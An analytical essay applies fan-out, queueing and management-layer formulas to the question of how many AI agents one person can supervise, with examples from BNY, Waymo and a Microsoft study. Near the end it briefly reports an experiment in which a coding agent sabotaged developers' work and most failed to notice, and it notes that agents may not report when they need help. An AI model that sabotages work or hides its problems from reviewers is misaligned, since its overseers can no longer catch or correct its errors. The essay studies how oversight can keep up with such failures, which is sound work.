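Robotics researchers have a similar measure. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots one user can operate effectively at once. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot does acceptable work before it needs attention, and on the interaction time, which is how long the user then spends on it:

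fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If an agent works well for 57 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the fan-out is 20. The supervisor spends three minutes on each of the 20 agents in turn and gets back to the first one after an hour.

Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the user has to remember what each one is doing. If the supervisor needs two extra minutes to recall how far each agent has got, the interaction time rises to five minutes and the fan-out falls to about 12.

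Neglect time can also be misleading. A designer can lengthen it by making a robot slower, which raises the fan-out but reduces the work done. A robot may also seem to be making progress towards its target while heading into a dead end. Similarly, a coding agent can work for hours on a bad design without asking for help. An agent's neglect time should end when its work starts to go wrong, even if the agent has not noticed.

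Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* explains how to measure these quantities. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in their tests with simulated robots searching an area, adding more than about eight robots brought little further benefit. Olsen and Wood expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for its operator:

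fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added these delays to the capacity formula, using a simulation in which each operator supervised four military drones. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67 percent, and by 36 percent even under supervision by exception. The same reductions would cut a fan-out of 20 to about seven and 13, respectively. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Office agents may need less constant attention than drones, but a supervisor can lose track of them too.

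### How long an agent waits for an answer

Supervising 20 agents that each need three minutes an hour takes up the whole hour. This works only if they take turns, and real requests often arrive together. If requests arrive at random and the time needed to answer them also varies randomly, the average wait for a single supervisor is

wait = load / (1 − load) × average answer time

Here the load is the share of the supervisor's time that the answers require. For agents that each ask one three-minute question an hour on average, the waits are:

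| Agents | Load | Average wait before the supervisor starts to answer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 14 | 70% | 7 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |

Going from 16 agents to 19 makes the wait almost five times as long. With 20 or more, the queue keeps growing if the agents carry on with other cases and send new questions while they wait. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't grow forever. Twenty such agents would wait about nine minutes per question and spend 82 percent of their time working.

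The supervisor's performance may suffer well before the queue becomes unmanageable. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In this example, that limit would be 14 agents.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, compares the wait for a reviewer with the time available to undo an action. If a payment becomes irreversible after 30 minutes, a clerk who reviews it after 57 minutes can record a mistake but not reverse it. The firm then has to add staff, escalate fewer cases or block that type of action. *SARC* treats an action as refused if nobody can review it in time. This is a sensible default for payments, and the refusals quickly show the firm when it has too few reviewers.

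Agents wait much less for answers when supervisors share a queue. Two clerks who share the questions from 32 agents each have the same load as one clerk with 16, but the average wait falls from 12 minutes to about five. With ten clerks and 160 agents, it is 37 seconds. A firm loses this advantage if each agent's questions go only to one particular clerk, but it can name one owner per agent and still let a pool of clerks answer the questions.

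### What gets lost between layers

A person who can't supervise 1,000 agents directly could put lead agents in charge of the others. Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that firms lose control as they add layers of management, because each layer carries out only part of what the one above intended. If 90 percent of the intent survives each handover, 66 percent (0.9⁴) remains after four.

This quantifies Simon's objection. A firm directing 10,000 agents needs four handovers with spans of ten but only two with spans of 100, in which case 81 percent of the intent reaches the agents. Wider spans may therefore improve control, as long as supervisors at each level can still keep up.

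The calculation assumes that every layer loses the same share of the information and that nobody restores what is missing. A firm can reduce the loss by giving each agent the original instruction word for word, whereas human managers tend to paraphrase. The agents may still interpret it differently. Information is also lost on the way back up, because a lead agent that summarises the work of hundreds of others will leave out most of it.

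Cheap agents could tempt firms to add supervisory layers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) presents a model in which the cheapest number of layers depends on how the costs of people and AI differ. A firm that considers only the cost of running a lead agent will overlook the cost of the misunderstandings the agent introduces.

### Whether a firm can measure requisite variety

In the 1950s the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proposed the law of requisite variety. It holds that a regulator can keep a system under control only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances it faces. A thermostat that can only turn on the heating, for example, can't cool a hot room.

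Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply this law to AI agents. They argue that human oversight without technical help must fail, because the variety of agents' behaviour grows rapidly with the number of agents and tools while human capacity stays the same. Their first condition for effective oversight is

*H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *O*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable something is. *A* is the agents' behaviour and *O* is the response of the people or systems overseeing them. *H*(*A* | *O*) is the uncertainty about the agents' behaviour that remains after observing the response.

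This condition is always true, so it can't be used to tell good oversight from bad. The right-hand side is the mutual information, the amount that the response reveals about the behaviour, and this can never exceed the entropy of the response. Even a clerk who approves everything meets the condition. The clerk's response never varies, so its entropy is zero, and it reveals nothing about what the agents did, so the right-hand side is zero too.

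Their second condition can fail:

*V*(human) × *G* ≥ *V*(agents)

*V* stands for variety, and *G* is the gain from tools that sort, summarise and route cases for the human supervisor. To test the condition, a firm has to decide what to count. An invoice agent that chooses among four tools at each of six steps has 4,096 possible sequences. A clerk who can approve, reject or ask a question has three responses, so *G* would have to be at least about 1,365. But most of those sequences call for the same response. If the firm counts only the situations that require different responses, there may be just three, and the clerk needs no tools. Telukunta and colleagues want firms to block deployment when the condition fails, but whether it fails can depend on what the firm counts.

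Some of the advice that comes with these formulas is still good. Telukunta and colleagues insist that a firm must have enough oversight for its busiest time, not only for the average. They also point out that a firm that makes agents very easy to deploy will soon have more agents than its supervisors can handle, unless it improves supervision at the same rate.

A firm can act on both points without measuring variety, by comparing the minutes its staff need to answer agents in the busiest hour with the minutes they have available.

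### The formulas applied to BNY, Waymo and the agent teams

At BNY, one executive oversaw nine digital employees, but the formula gives a much smaller span for the people who review the payment agent's work. That agent submits every correction to a person, so in Garicano's terms *F* is zero and the span is 1/*h*. If the agent takes 30 seconds per correction and a reviewer takes two minutes, *h* is 4 and each reviewer can supervise a quarter of an agent, so an agent working without a pause would need four reviewers.

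Waymo had about 23 cars on the road for each remote assistant on duty, if the cars averaged 15 miles per hour. An assistant could therefore give each car an average of at most 2.6 minutes per hour. If the longer stops that Waymo reports in California took five minutes each, they would have used only about 22 seconds of an assistant's time per car per hour. This excludes other requests, because their number is confidential.

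Waymo also benefits from sharing one queue among about 70 people, although they aren't all certified for every type of request. On an ordinary day, a car should rarely wait long for a free assistant. The blackout removed this advantage. If 500 cars request help at once and each answer takes a minute, 70 assistants need about seven minutes to reach the last car. By then the first cars may need help again at the next dark traffic signal.

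The bank in McKinsey's example had five people supervising 100 agents, or 20 each. Each supervisor had at most three minutes per agent for every hour the agents worked. This would be enough to answer an occasional question about old code, but not to read much of the new code.

The formula gives no upper limit for Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents, because no questions reached a researcher and 1 − *F* was zero. That was safe because Lean checked the proofs. But 1 − *F* would also be zero for agents that never ask for help, even when they need it. Before a firm relies on a very wide span, it needs to know what catches errors the agents don't report.

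### Where agents differ from staff

All these formulas come from work with people, robots or telephone calls, and agents break some of the assumptions behind them.

Copies of an agent share the same faults, so 100 copies may all fail on an unusual invoice, whereas 100 human clerks would make different mistakes and some would get it right. In the earlier example, 100 agents processed 400 invoices an hour and escalated 20. If a large software supplier changed the invoice format that most companies use and the agents escalated every invoice, the clerk would receive 20 hours of work each hour. It would be worse if all the copies misread the new format and escalated nothing. Telukunta and colleagues recommend using different models for critical work, so that they are less likely to fail together. However, an engineer can fix a shared fault in every copy with one correction.

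Agents also keep working when their supervisor goes home. Suppose a clerk works eight hours a day and supervises 16 agents that each ask one three-minute question an hour. If the agents move on to other cases while they wait, they produce 256 questions overnight, which take nearly 13 hours to answer, so the clerk can never catch up. Without a night shift, the clerk can supervise only six such agents. If the agents stop at their first question, the clerk finds 16 questions in the morning, but the firm has lost most of the night's work.

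Human staff learn from the answers they get. A clerk who has asked how to treat a supplier's discount seldom needs to ask again, so an experienced team usually takes less of a manager's time. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg leave out this learning by assuming that no problem comes up twice. An agent will often ask the same question again unless somebody changes its instructions or memory. If 100 agents each ask about the discount once a week, the clerk who answers them spends five hours a week repeating the answer. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) suggests that firms could use people's answers to retrain the model. Adding the rule to the agents' instructions and testing it would usually be enough, and this might take an hour and would help every copy at once.

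A supervisor of agents needs time to do more than answer questions. If clerks spend 95 percent of their time on the queue, nobody has time to remove the causes of the questions, and the queue doesn't get shorter.

### How many agents people run in practice

Few studies have directly measured how many AI agents one person can supervise. The most useful is *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026), written mostly by Microsoft Research staff. The team first interviewed 14 colleagues who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. Most worked with two to four at once, most commonly three. The most each had ever run ranged from three to eight, except for one person who sent small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud.

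One developer who ran five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". By the fan-out formula, a person fully occupied by five or six agents gives each one 10 to 12 minutes an hour. A fan-out of 20 would require cutting that to three minutes.

Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps developers plan parallel tasks and shows which agents are waiting for input. They asked 16 developers to work on two small apps, one with the tool and one without. Each app had six tasks and a limit of 20 minutes. The averages were:

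| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |

The tool seems to have let developers keep more agents busy, since the same people used both set-ups and the researchers varied the order. But the developers did not feel significantly more in control with it, or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong.

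The numbers may also understate how many agents a developer can supervise. Two of the six tasks required changes to the same file, and another had to build on an earlier one, so only four could start at once without conflict. The developers ran an average of 3.25 agents, so the supply of tasks may have limited them more than their attention did. Nearly all of them also rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced with parallel agents, and practice might let them handle more.

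The study probably overstates how many agents people can supervise well, because nobody had to review the code. The developers using the tool spent about 14 minutes on their tasks. Five minutes of review per completed task would have added another 28 minutes, roughly tripling the total, so a careful reviewer might manage only one agent in the time these developers spent on three. Hurried reviews would not help much. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their work.

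*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that it is still an open question how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. To answer it for one kind of work, a firm could randomly assign its reviewers two, four, eight or 16 agents for several weeks, plant errors in the agents' output and count how many each group catches. The right number of agents would be the largest at which reviewers still catch enough of the errors. The manufacturer could run this test on old invoices, before any supplier is affected.
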